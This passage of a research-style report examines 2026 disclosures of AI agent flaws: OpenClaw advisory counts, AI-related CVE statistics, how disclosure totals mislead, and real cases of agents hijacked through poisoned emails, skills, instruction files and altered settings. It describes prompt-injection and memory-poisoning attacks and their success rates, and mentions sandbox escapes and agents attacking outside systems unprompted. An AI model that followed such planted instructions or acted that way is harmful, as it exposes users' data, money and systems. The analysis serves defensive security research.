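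BragJack is just as hard to count because it is one technique that affects five products. Some of the demonstrations reached files, sensors and browser data, according to The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026).

### Ten days in July

Four research results appeared within about ten days in July 2026. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026), published in The Next Web, presented them as four ways of breaking AI agents through the same underlying flaw. Only two hijacked an agent, Manifold's with a forged click in Claude for Chrome and the other with a false memory planted by email. The remaining two were a study of poisoning a model and a measurement of connectors, which link an assistant to services such as email.

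The memory attack closely resembles MemGhost, described in a paper of 6 July, and may be the same work. According to The Hacker News' *New MemGhost Attack Plants Persistent False Memories in AI Agents* (2026), the researchers trained a model to write emails that make an agent save a false fact about its user without mentioning it. One such fact was that the user's daily transfer limit had risen to $10,000. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the agent saved the fact without telling the user and the fact then affected its answers in a later session. In 56 new test cases, the attack succeeded 87.5 per cent of the time against OpenClaw running in the background on GPT-5.4, and 71.4 per cent of the time against an agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code toolkit. The tests began with the email already in the inbox, so they don't show whether a spam filter would have stopped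 it.

Adversa AI later described the July cluster as "working exploits against production agents" by four independent teams. It said the attacks always entered through content the agent read, never through code the attacker ran. That doesn't fit Manifold's attack, in which the attacker's extension runs code to forge the click. It also doesn't fit a measurement of connectors.

July was a busy month for disclosures even without the four. Adversa AI's list includes the flaws in Kiro, Cursor and Agent Builder, and a collection of seven sandbox escapes across four coding agents. But its 20 items are links to reading material, and some cover the same flaws. The Kiro flaw appears twice, in its finders' own account and in a news report, and Constantin's article about the cluster is also an item. Adding up such lists month by month would therefore measure publicity as well as flaws.

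### OpenClaw's advisories

OpenClaw is the best-measured case because outsiders can count its public advisories on GitHub. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) covers 470 advisories from 31 January to 15 April 2026 and divides them into three waves. The first came from a coordinated audit. The second began while developers were still merging fixes from the first, and more than doubled the total in under two weeks. The third was larger but spread over six and a half weeks.

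For *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) then retrieved all 602 advisories the project had published by 15 May. The daily rates below are simple averages that include the first and last day of each period.

| Period in 2026 | Advisories | Days | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January to 16 February | 73 | 17 | 4.3 |
| 17 to 28 February | 150 | 12 | 12.5 |
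| 1 March to 15 April | 247 | 46 | 5.4 |
| 16 April to 15 May (602 minus 470) | 132 | 30 | 4.4 |
| Whole period, from the later total | 602 | 105 | 5.7 |

The pace therefore rose steeply in the second half of February, fell by more than half in March and early April, and seems to have fallen slightly further after that. The last month's figure, 132, is the least reliable because it comes from subtracting one study's total from another's. Suwansathit and colleagues counted advisories "filed against" OpenClaw, while Zhang and colleagues counted those that GitHub listed as published when they retrieved them. If the two rules differ, the 132 includes the whole discrepancy. The earlier study's own figures don't quite match either. Its February snapshot contains 190 advisories, but the first two waves add up to 223, perhaps because the researchers took the snapshot before the month ended.

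From March to mid-May the pace was fairly steady, at about four to six advisories a day. Another comparison shows an apparent rise, largely because it leaves out advisories that were probably mostly early ones. Zhang and colleagues matched 446 of the 602 advisories to the vulnerable code. Of these, 229 date from before 1 April, or 3.8 a day, and 217 from the following six weeks, or 4.8 a day. They dropped 130 advisories whose fixes they couldn't trace and 26 whose code their tools couldn't scan. Suwansathit and colleagues had already counted 223 advisories by the end of February, nearly as many as Zhang and colleagues kept for the whole period to the end of March.

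### Which parts of OpenClaw had the flaws

Suwansathit and colleagues also sorted the advisories by the part of the system where the faulty operation took place.

| Component | What it does | February snapshot | April total | April share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Checks connections and passes messages between the other parts | 40 | 121 | 25.7% |
| Channels | Take in messages from services such as Telegram and Slack | 35 | 119 | 25.3% |
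| Command policy | Decides which commands may run | 46 | 77 | 16.4% |
| Tool dispatch | Turns the model's requests into actions | 40 | 69 | 14.7% |
| Container | Confines the agent's tools | 17 | 39 | 8.3% |
| Plugins and skills | Add abilities written by other people | 7 | 28 | 6.0% |
| Context window | Holds everything the model reads in a session | 5 | 11 | 2.3% |
| Other | Host computer, model provider, links between agents | 0 | 6 | 1.3% |

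The gateway and the channels make up just over half of the total. The gateway also had the most serious flaws, with 7 rated critical and 47 rated high. OpenClaw supports 15 messaging services, and the code for each one separately checked who was allowed to give the agent orders. Many of the channel flaws arose because these checks relied on identity details that the sender could change.

Only about 2 per cent of the advisories concern the context window, where prompt injection occurs, but that figure doesn't measure injection's share of the danger. An advisory describes a fault in code that the maintainers can correct, and the study files it under the component that contains the fault. If an email hijacks the agent and then exploits a weak command check, the advisory will probably concern the command check. An injection that succeeds solely by manipulating the model's behaviour may produce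 no advisory. MemGhost needed only OpenClaw's ordinary ability to read email and write to its own memory files.

Of Zhang and colleagues' 446 advisories, 12 are critical, 134 high, 250 medium and 50 low in severity. The most common type of flaw, with 77 cases, is an authorisation error, in which the software lets someone do something they have no right to do. The kinds of flaw changed little over the spring. The researchers wrote rules for two automatic code scanners using only the advisories from before April, then tested them on the later ones. One scanner's detection rate rose from 65.5 to 66.8 per cent, and the other's fell from 79.0 to 75.1 per cent. The test was generous because it counted any warning in a file changed by the fix as a detection, but the rates should still have dropped sharply if the later flaws had been of a new kind.

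*X.js* (2026), a collection of flaws in software for Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside the browser, includes 56 OpenClaw advisories. Of these, 50 concern a class of flaw that the project had already patched at least once. The later advisories may concern different code, so the same bugs did not necessarily come back. But the repetition also suggests that much of OpenClaw's total comes from people finding the same few kinds of mistake in one place after another, often only days apart.

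### Smaller counts of the same project

Other lists give much lower numbers for OpenClaw. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) cites public trackers with more than 100 advisories and more than 10 CVEs by April 2026, when Suwansathit and colleagues listed 470 advisories. It describes four days in March, when a tracker gained nine entries, as the peak of disclosure. That is 2.3 entries a day, less than half OpenClaw's average rate of new advisories in that period. Disclosure actually peaked two or three weeks earlier.

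Much of the gap comes from the difference between an advisory and a CVE. A project can publish its own advisories, but only an authorised body can assign a CVE. *OpenClaw Advisory Surge Highlights Gaps Between GHSA and CVE Tracking* (Gooding, 2026) reports that OpenClaw published more than 200 advisories within three weeks of going viral, and that only some of them had CVEs. Lists can also count a flaw more than once. Corgea, which scans software for known flaws, shows 100 OpenClaw advisories on its page, some of them labelled "Duplicate Advisory".

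*Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) draws on public complaints. The researchers collected 358 issues with a security label from OpenClaw's GitHub page and, after checking them by hand, kept 180 that described a concrete problem. The raw count would therefore have overstated the number of concrete problems by a factor of about two. They also searched more than 25,000 Reddit posts from January to July 2026 and found 162 relevant ones. The issues and posts are reports of concerns, and the researchers did not test whether an attacker could exploit them.

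### OpenClaw after May

For *Agents on the Patch Path*, Segal, Segal and colleagues (2026) downloaded every advisory that GitHub's staff had reviewed by 23 September 2026. OpenClaw had 629, more than any other project in the database, which goes back to 2017. TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software, was second with 421.

The count of 602 covers advisories that the OpenClaw project published, and the count of 629 covers those that passed GitHub's review. GitHub may not have reviewed all of the project's advisories, and its database also includes records from other sources. The difference of 27 is therefore not a reliable measure of how many advisories OpenClaw gained in four months.

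As a rougher comparison, OpenClaw would have published about 1,350 advisories by 23 September if it had kept up its spring average of 5.7 a day. The count of 629 would fit that total only if GitHub had left more than half of the advisories unreviewed. Segal and colleagues found an average wait of about three weeks between publication and review in 2026, so ordinary delay would explain only a small part of such a gap. The pace probably fell over the summer, but it's impossible to tell by how much without a monthly breakdown. For all software, the same download contained 10,492 advisories from 2026, roughly three times the number for each of the previous three years, but a running total can't show whether the pace changed over the summer.

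The same study identifies 469 advisories as associated with AI coding agents, almost exactly the size of the first OpenClaw collection. In these cases, there was evidence that a coding agent had helped write the fix, or at least that the project used one. The figure is therefore not a count of flaws in agents, though readers could easily mistake it for one.

### Counts of AI-related CVEs

The largest published totals cover AI in general. In *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, a report for the security company Trend Micro, Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues counted 2,130 AI-related CVEs in 2025, up 34.6 per cent from 1,583 the year before. They searched a database of 330,239 CVEs for keywords and had a language model check the matches. They sorted the results into eight categories, and one CVE can belong to several.

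Very few of the 6,086 AI-related CVEs that the researchers found for 2018 to 2025 are exploits against agents. More than half concern graphics processors and other hardware, mostly memory errors in software such as Nvidia's drivers. Agentic AI, the category closest to computer-use agents, had 263 CVEs in 2025, about 12 per cent of that year's total. A CVE records a flaw, whether or not anyone has built a working exploit for it. The count also leaves out agent flaws that never received a CVE, such as Comment and Control.

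The narrower categories grew faster than the whole. Agentic AI rose from 74 CVEs in 2024 to 263 in 2025, and MCP servers rose from none to 95. But the MCP category contains 102 CVEs in total. The other seven would date from 2023 or earlier, and Anthropic didn't release the protocol until November 2024. Either the figures contain an error or the category includes records in which "MCP" stands for something else, as He and colleagues found in most of the records they examined. Their stricter count, over a slightly longer period, was 24.

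In Girnus and colleagues' table, the total for AI as a whole rose by 891 in 2024, or 129 per cent, and by a smaller 547 in 2025. They label 2025 a year of "sustained acceleration", but that description fits the agent and MCP categories better than the total.

Academic output has grown as well. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) found 39 papers published in under two years on how to contain what coding agents run, most of them from the latest year. It includes only four disclosed CVEs. Researchers in this field have mainly proposed new defences, so the growth in papers doesn't imply that flaws are increasing.

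Trend Micro's series ends in 2025, so it doesn't cover the second half of 2026. The company forecast 2,800 to 3,600 AI-related CVEs for 2026, including 350 to 550 for agentic AI and 180 to 280 for MCP servers. A single project could affect the total. In 2021, Google's audits of TensorFlow helped push the AI total from 194 to 539, a spike that Girnus and colleagues call artificial. OpenClaw's advisories could have a similar effect on the 2026 figure, depending on how many received CVEs.

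## What can a count of disclosures show about security?

Google's 2021 audits of TensorFlow produced a surge of CVEs without making the software any less secure, because the flaws were already there. Disclosures about agents may be rising because researchers are likewise looking harder for flaws or because vendors are releasing less secure products, and the total alone can't show which.

### Four factors behind the number

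The number of published reports is the product of four quantities:

reports = products examined × effort per product × flaws found per unit of effort × share published

Suppose researchers examine ten products for 100 hours each and find one flaw every 50 hours, or 20 in all. A year later they examine 20 products for 300 hours each and find one flaw every 100 hours, or 60 in all. If the share of flaws published stays the same, reports triple even though each flaw takes twice as long to find, because researchers spent six times as many hours looking.

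A reader who saw only the reports could not rule out a second history, in which researchers spent 100 hours on each of the same ten products and found a flaw every 17 hours, which also gives about 60 flaws. The first history suggests that the products have become harder to attack, and the second suggests that they have become easier.

Even the number of flaws found per hour is an imperfect measure of security, because it depends on the researchers' skill and tools as well as on how many flaws the software contains. A better tool raises the number without any change in the software.

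The share of flaws that is published can rise or fall. Google's researchers say that large cloud providers routinely fix flaws found by AI without requesting a CVE, according to ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026). Most commercial agents run partly in the cloud, so many of their flaws may never enter the CVE catalogue. Vendors can also limit the number of reports they receive. Apple has capped bug bounty submissions after a flood of them, according to YesWeHack's *One-upmanship on sandbox escapes, record-breaking Patch Tuesdays, the next evolution in pentesting* (2026).

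Publication also lags behind discovery. For *SoK*, a preprint based on a decade of vulnerability records, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) sampled 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, Trend Micro's disclosure programme. The median time from report to release was between 96 and 119 days in every year since 2016. Many of the flaws that such a programme publishes in October were therefore found by early summer.

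The published figures may leave out a large and growing backlog of reported flaws. By early November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to outside software maintainers, who had fixed 629 of them. Some of the other 4,458 may be invalid or trivial. But if maintainers work through them next year, disclosures will rise even without new findings from Anthropic.

### Disclosures across all software

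A rise in agent disclosures means little unless it is compared with the rise for all software, which was sharp in 2026. In mid-year, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) forecast about 66,000 CVEs for the year, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026). FIRST had raised its forecast because the number of CVEs in the first four months was well above expectations.

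How far the count is ahead of the forecast depends on the baseline. Gamblin's *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (2026) compares the count with a February forecast of 43,757 and finds the forecast 46 per cent too low. But Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026* (2026) gives a higher figure for the same forecast and says that FIRST considered 70,000 to 100,000 possible.

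The mid-year forecast was also far too low. Gamblin's model had projected 5,784 CVE records for October, but Lbath and colleagues counted 16,949, up from 4,302 in January. They counted 89,749 from January to October, compared with 39,638 in the same months of 2025.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) covers the period to August. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. That is slightly more than double, though a later article on the same site says they "nearly doubled". Google's January figure is about 17 per cent higher than Lbath and colleagues' figure, so the two must have counted differently.

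Some CVE records also name whoever found the flaw. In the first ten months of 2026, they credited 10,326 different finders, up from 3,987 a year earlier. The number of finders grew 2.6-fold while the number of credited records grew 2.1-fold, so records per finder fell by about a fifth. This resembles the worked example, in which more people search and each finds less. The comparison is rough, because only 43 per cent of the 2026 records name a finder, and a newcomer with one discovery counts as much as a large team. But newcomers received 70 per cent of the credits, up from 51 per cent in 2025, which suggests that much of the growth came from people who had not published flaws before.

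Severity ratings don't settle whether software got worse. Lbath and colleagues found that the share of records rated critical or high rose from 46 per cent in 2025 to 56 per cent in July to October 2026. Trend Micro's *making sense of the vulnpocalypse* (2026) says that the share rated critical roughly halved as the total grew. Both could be right if the share rated high rose by more than the share rated critical fell. The two findings may also cover different periods.

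The severity of reported flaws also depends on where researchers look. Google found that half of the flaws probably discovered by AI let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26 per cent of other flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) reports that Google attributes the difference to researchers' tendency to point AI agents at critical infrastructure.

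### How much AI and backlogs explain

Lbath and colleagues identified records that credit an AI system or appear on a lab's or vendor's list of AI discoveries. There were 268 in 2025 and 2,290 in the first ten months of 2026. That increase is about 4 per cent of the overall rise of some 50,000 records. AI's true contribution is probably much larger, because most records don't name the tool that found the flaw and the catalogue has no standard label for AI.

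The indirect evidence is stronger. Records that vendors and projects issued for their own software rose 2.8-fold in 2026, after growing no more than 1.3-fold in any year from 2019 to 2025. Records from third parties, such as independent researchers, rose only 1.6-fold. Vendors always had access to their own code, so a plausible explanation is that they suddenly got better at searching it. Oracle's July update fixed 1,449 flaws, up from 309 a year earlier, according to Carrier Management (2026).

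Reports of serious flaws at least ten years old were 6 to 11 times as frequent in late 2026 as in 2025. Careless programming in 2026 cannot have caused those flaws. However, outside the Linux kernel, Lbath and colleagues could date only 2 to 3 per cent of records, and the share of old flaws among the dated records rose by only 6 to 9 percentage points. Newer flaws therefore also contributed to the increase.

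Changes in record-keeping also explain part of the rise. GitHub issued 4,313 CVEs from January to April 2026, up from 785 a year earlier. Gamblin attributes this to a larger team and a campaign to assign CVEs to advisories that had none. GitHub's increase made up more than half of the net growth in all CVEs over those months, while flaws found by AI were less than 1 per cent of the total. He concludes that the catalogue is covering more of the flaws that exist, and that growth should level off once GitHub has cleared its backlog.

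The rise had not levelled off by October. GitHub's extra 3,500 CVEs from those four months equal only about 7 per cent of the ten-month rise, so that early campaign cannot explain most of it. GitHub may have continued the campaign, and Lbath and colleagues still list the company among the six issuers responsible for two thirds of the increase. But those six also include Oracle, Chrome and Microsoft, which mostly report flaws in their own products. Neither study reports how many of the year's records came from clearing backlogs.

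Accounts of FIRST's forecast also differ on what is causing the rise. Help Net Security attributes it mostly to AI tools that search for flaws. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026), a summary by the Asia-Pacific internet registry, gives more weight to wider coverage of open-source software. The evidence suggests that record-keeping was the main cause early in the year and that AI-assisted searching became increasingly important later, but nobody has measured how much each contributed.

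### Agents against that background

Google tracked 2,076 flaws in AI-related software between January 2025 and August 2026, more than 1,500 of them from 2026. That implies an average of fewer than 50 a month in 2025 and nearly 190 a month in 2026, about a fourfold increase. Reports of flaws in software generally grew 2.3-fold over a similar period. Reports for AI-related software therefore grew faster, but nearly half of their increase would have occurred even at the general rate.

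The remaining difference could come from any of the four factors. Both the number of AI products and researchers' interest in them have grown. About half of the 2026 flaws were in frameworks for building agents, such as Flowise and Langflow, so these figures are only an indirect guide to browser and desktop agents. Google also appears to use a much narrower definition than Girnus and colleagues, who counted far more flaws in 2025 alone.

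AI tools also make it easier to find flaws in agents. NebuSec generated its Linux exploits against Muse automatically, and Vercel credited Claude with helping to find one of its flaws. Lbath and colleagues project that the cost of a confirmed finding will soon be falling by a factor of about 4.7 each year. If it does, a researcher with a fixed budget could find almost five times as many flaws in unchanged software a year later, as long as enough remained.

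A further problem with counting exploits instead of flaws is that the count can include exploits that don't work. After PHP's developers fixed two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed proofs of concept that didn't work appeared online, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026). Language models can produce a plausible exploit with little effort, and someone then has to test each one. A rising number of published exploits is therefore weak evidence about security unless the person counting has confirmed that they work.

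### Does finding flaws use them up?

If a product has a limited number of flaws, each fix leaves fewer for attackers to find, so a surge of disclosures would be good for security in the long run. If flaws are effectively unlimited, fixing a few hundred makes little difference, and publishing them may mainly help attackers.

Researchers have debated for two decades whether finding vulnerabilities depletes the supply. According to Lbath and colleagues, Eric Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2005) found no clear depletion in mature software. Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter's *Milk or Wine* (2006) found a decline in vulnerabilities in OpenBSD, an operating system that had been audited for years. The records for 2026 show no sign of exhaustion so far, but some practitioners expect the surge to end once AI tools have searched existing code.

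In 2026, new tools exposed flaws that had gone unnoticed for a decade or more, some of them in code that experts and older tools had searched for years. Those earlier searches may have found most of what their methods could detect. A falling rate of discovery may therefore show only that one search method is reaching its limits, not that few flaws remain.

Depletion also requires the software to stay in place long enough for repairs to accumulate. Suppose a product has 100 flaws, and each month researchers find and fix a fifth of those that remain. They find 20 in the first month, 16 in the second, about 7 in the sixth and fewer than 2 in the twelfth. If the vendor also releases a new version every three months that adds 40 new flaws, the number of remaining flaws settles at about 82 just after each release, and researchers keep finding about 40 a quarter.

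In that steady state, the rate of disclosure reflects how fast the vendor adds flaws. A second product could start with ten times as many flaws and end up with the same disclosure rate under the same rules.

Agents resemble the second case more than OpenBSD. Vendors replace the model every few months and add features to the harness between replacements. Atlas existed for only ten months, so nobody will learn whether years of repairs would have made its flaws rare. The harness can still improve if vendors keep its code when they replace the model. For example, Manifold's forged click exploited code that three of Anthropic's models shared, so one sound repair would protect all three.

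The assumption that each fix leaves one fewer flaw fits the model itself poorly, because its susceptibility to persuasion can't be divided into separate items. A new model may resist attacks that worked on the old one even though nobody fixed anything in particular, and it may be vulnerable to others that researchers haven't tried. It can also inherit a weakness, as Google's Gemini models apparently did with instructions in invisible characters. Past fixes are therefore poor evidence about a new model's security until someone tests it.

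### One weakness or many flaws

A rival explanation for the steady run of exploits is that researchers keep rediscovering one structural weakness, which is that models cannot reliably separate instructions from data. PleaseFix, EchoLeak and the WhatsApp attack on Atlas targeted different products and used different routes to steal data or cause an unwanted action, but all depended on an agent following text that a stranger had written. If so, 20 such disclosures would all demonstrate the same problem, and their pace would mainly reflect how often vendors connect a susceptible model to something new.

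This explanation fits the best-known attacks on browser agents well but fits the large public counts poorly. Few of OpenClaw's advisories concern the part of the system where injections occur, and most of the MCP flaws that He and colleagues collected came from unchecked input, a mistake just as common in products with no language model.

However, the counts are a weak test of the structural explanation because they leave out many injections that succeed through the model's behaviour alone. A fall in OpenClaw's advisories would therefore not show that agents had become more resistant to injection.

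### Observations that would tell the explanations apart

Three kinds of evidence would be more informative than another total.

| Observation | If researchers are working through a limited stock of flaws | If one weakness keeps returning |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrence after a fix | Fixes usually hold, and later flaws have different causes | The same result soon becomes possible by a slightly different route |
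| Independent rediscovery | Different teams increasingly report the same specific flaws | Different teams find the same technique in product after product |
| Effort per new exploit | Rises as the easier flaws disappear | Stays low, even on products that vendors have repeatedly patched |

It is easiest to check whether a flaw persists after a patch. Researchers quickly got around the first patches for ClaudeBleed and PleaseFix, but patches for ordinary software fail too. Lbath and colleagues cite an earlier study of 4,080 security patches, about 7 per cent of which did not fully remove the flaw. To get a comparable rate for agents, someone would have to retest every published fix, because failed patches attract more attention than those that hold.

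The retest would also have to distinguish an attacker rewording an injection to get past a filter, which exploits the same weakness again, from a developer omitting an access check from a second messaging service after fixing the first, which repeats an ordinary mistake. The repeated classes of flaw among OpenClaw's advisories are therefore not evidence of a weakness in the model.

Rediscovery can give a rough estimate of how many flaws remain. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking a catch, releasing it and counting how many marked fish are in the next catch. If two teams each find 20 flaws and 10 of them are found by both, the estimated total is 20 × 20 ÷ 10, or 40. If only one is found by both, the estimate is 400. A large overlap suggests that fixing the known flaws will remove a good part of the risk.

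The method assumes that the teams search independently and that all flaws are equally easy to find, but neither is true of agents. Researchers read each other's work and concentrate on popular products, and those who use the same AI model may find the same flaws because of it. This increases the overlap between the teams' findings and makes the estimate too low.

The available rates of rediscovery are hard to compare. Lbath and colleagues cite a 2017 estimate that other people rediscover about 5.7 per cent of privately held zero-days (flaws unknown to the vendor) each year. Two of the 15 issues in *Takedown*, the study of coding agents, were duplicates. That share is higher, but the sample is tiny. Rediscovery may be becoming more common in all software. In October 2026, three parties reported the same PHP flaw within six weeks.

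The most revealing measure of security would be the effort an attack takes, but researchers seldom report it. Zenity's attack on Atlas needed more elaborate deception than Rehberger's 2024 demonstration against Claude, which suggests that attacks on the better-defended products now take more work. But the two attacks had different targets and goals, and Zenity doesn't say how many hours or failed attempts its attack took.

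A team could account for effort by spending the same number of hours attacking each new version of an agent and recording how often its attacks succeeded. It would also need to report the versions it failed to hijack, since a list of successes leaves them out, and repeat some tests with its old tools to check whether a change came from the agent or from better tools. Lbath and colleagues recommend that people who search for flaws with AI publish the number of targets and reports behind each result. If researchers who study agents did the same, readers could fill in two of the four factors that a bare count omits.

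## How often do real attackers exploit agents?

Nearly all the attacks described so far were tests in which researchers hijacked agents on their own accounts and machines. There is much less evidence of criminals hijacking agents. A hostile instruction on a web page shows only that somebody wrote it. Evidence that the attack reached a real user's machine is stronger, and evidence that a victim lost data, money or control of a system is stronger still. News reports tend to describe all of these as attacks "in the wild". Agents that attack outside systems without anyone hijacking them, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, are a separate problem.

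### Injected instructions on live websites

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. The addresses made up about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. After removing tutorials, news articles and other harmless matches, the researchers confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. Results from two services that catalogue internet-connected machines brought the total to 15,387.

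Most of these injections had little in common with the attacks that security researchers demonstrate. The table lists the injections' apparent purposes, and one injection can have several.

| Apparent purpose | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, usually by making it produce rubbish | 8,894 |
| Stop it reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Make it reveal that it is an AI | 3,096 |
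| Override its instructions for no clear reason | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, website or person | 1,521 |
| Extract data | 13 |

Nine of the 13 that tried to extract data asked only for the developer's hidden instructions, and four asked for other secrets. Many of the rest came from site owners who wanted to keep AI crawlers away from their material.

Khodayari and colleagues tested whether the injections had any effect by asking 13 models to summarise 100 of the pages, each in four formats. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 of the 5,200 trials, or 1.6 per cent. Closed models such as OpenAI's followed it in 5 of 800. The rate was highest, at 8 per cent, for small open models given the page as plain text, which removes the clues that a passage was invisible to human readers. In another 654 trials the model gave no usable answer, often because the page was too long.

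These rates can't be applied to real agents. The models had no tools and no access to anyone's accounts, so following an instruction might only mean answering in German. Most of the injections were also crude. A skilled attacker tests an attack beforehand, as Zenity did with its calendar invitation, and an injection written to look like part of the user's task may contain none of the phrases searched for. The archive also leaves out email, most social media and any page that shows its hostile text only to AI visitors.

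Google scanned the same archive and published its findings in April 2026. It searched for common phrases, had its Gemini model judge the intent of each match, and then had people review the results. It too found mostly pranks and attempts to influence search results or deter AI crawlers. A few pages tried to steal data or delete files, but Google saw no significant use of the data-theft techniques that researchers had published in 2025. The malicious category grew by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no count, so the increase could be a handful of pages or thousands.

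Security companies have described individual pages in more detail. Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, presents 12 cases in *Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026), including pages that tell an agent to buy running shoes, make a donation or send $5,000 through PayPal. The most elaborate, an advertisement for "military glasses" that Unit 42 considers a scam, contained 24 hidden attempts to persuade an AI reviewer to approve it. Unit 42 says that attackers have "actively weaponized" injection, but it knows of no confirmed case in which such a page fooled a working ad-review system. It grades severity by what the page's author wanted, so a page that tells an agent to delete its database counts as critical even if no agent obeys.

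Forcepoint's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* lists ten more payloads, whose aims include fraud and stealing access keys. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither Forcepoint nor Google found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Forcepoint does suspect organised tooling because the same wording appears on several sites, but this is weak evidence, since people also copy joke injections. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95 per cent of all injections, and the most common one asks the model for random numbers.

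Signs of more serious criminal interest appeared in the summer of 2026. In July the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to steer agents into making cryptocurrency payments, according to *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026). That month Proofpoint, which sells email security, found injection tools for sale on criminal forums and called them "still experimental". The tools sell for about $150 a month and up, according to *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026). Neither report establishes that the tools have worked on anyone.

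### Attacks that reached real users

The best-documented criminal cases involve coding agents and personal agents, and they have relied more on tampered software than on injected web pages.

| Case | Attacker's route | Intended role of the agent | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q, July 2025 | Poisoned software release | Delete data | Reached users, no known harm |
| Nx, August 2025 | Poisoned package | Search for secrets | Confirmed theft |
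| OpenClaw skills, early 2026 | Poisoned add-ons | Help install malware | Hostile content found online |
| Claude Code settings, 2026 | Altered settings after a break-in | Fetch a backdoor when started | Confirmed intrusion |
| Planted instruction file | Injection | Install malware, steal log-ins | Attempt on one customer's machine |

#### Amazon Q

Amazon Q Developer is a coding agent that developers can add to the Visual Studio Code editor. In July 2025 an outside hacker submitted a change to its public code and got it into the product, according to mbgsec's *Amazon AI coding agent hacked to inject data wiping commands* (2025). AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) attributes this to an access token with overly broad permissions. Amazon unknowingly released the altered version to all users on 17 July. Outside researchers reported the problem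 on 23 July, and Amazon released a clean version the next day.

The added code contained instructions for the agent to wipe data. It ran whenever a developer opened the extension, but an error in the code kept it from reaching the agent, according to *CVE-2025-8217* (2025), an entry in the database of Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE. AWS said no customer resources were affected. The hacker wanted to expose what they called Amazon's "AI security theater", BeyondMachines reports.

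The attacker put the prompt inside the product itself, so this was not an indirect injection, in which an agent encounters malicious text while reading someone else's content. A model trained to treat web pages as untrusted would not necessarily have treated this prompt the same way.

#### Nx

Nx is a popular tool for building JavaScript software. In August 2025 an attacker exploited a flaw in the project's automated GitHub workflow, obtained the key for publishing new versions, and released malicious ones. Installing them ran a hidden script that collected passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallets. If the script found a coding agent on the machine, such as Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI or Amazon Q, it prompted the agent to search for more files worth stealing. The script then posted the stolen data in public repositories under the victims' own GitHub accounts, which showed that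 the theft was real.

The agents played a secondary role in this attack, because the attacker's script was already running with the developer's permissions and could have searched the disk itself. Using an agent saved the attacker from writing a thorough search program, and the agent's activity may have looked less suspicious to security software.

#### OpenClaw skills

A skill is a set of written instructions, sometimes with code, that teaches an agent a new task. Soon after OpenClaw became popular in early 2026, researchers found hundreds of malicious skills on its public marketplace. Many were disguised as cryptocurrency tools, with instructions to install a supposed prerequisite that was actually password-stealing malware. Real criminals made these skills, but their presence on the marketplace doesn't show how many people lost anything through them.

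Later evidence suggests that malicious skills often rely on text instead of code. Ox Security analysed 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*. Among the skills it flagged as suspicious, 26 per cent contained prompt injection or "tool poisoning", in which a tool's description carries hostile instructions. None ran code when installed. Another finding was that 44 per cent of the flagged skills told the agent to send data out, though this can be a legitimate part of a skill's job. These percentages cover only flagged skills, so they don't measure how common malicious skills are. Ox also has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells software security.

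#### Claude Code's settings

In November 2026 Google reported that a group it links to North Korea had used Claude Code in attacks on cryptocurrency companies in North America and Europe. According to Help Net Security, the attackers posed as recruiters with AI-generated profile photographs, invited employees to a bogus meeting site, and used it to persuade them to run "diagnostic" scripts. Once inside, the attackers changed Claude Code's settings files in the companies' private code so that starting the agent automatically downloaded a backdoor, a program that lets an attacker return.

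The attackers got in by deceiving people, and the agent only helped them spread and keep their access. They used the agent without an injection or an exploit of a software flaw. The harness followed its settings, so the model didn't need to read or misunderstand anything. The case is still the clearest example of a capable group using a coding agent in a real intrusion. Help Net Security doesn't say what the group stole afterwards.

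#### A file in the Downloads folder

TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* reports that Forever Security, the company that found the Dispatch flaw, discovered a hostile instruction file in a customer's Downloads folder. This case is the closest match to the researchers' demonstrations. Coding agents look for such files and follow them as guidance from the project's owner. This one looked like ordinary engineering notes but contained instructions to install malware and send out log-in tokens.

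Forever Security says it stopped the attack before it did meaningful damage. The company couldn't determine how the file had arrived, but assumes a compromised website made the browser download it. It then reproduced the attack on Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. This is good evidence that someone tried to hijack an agent by injection, though it rests on one company's account of one machine.

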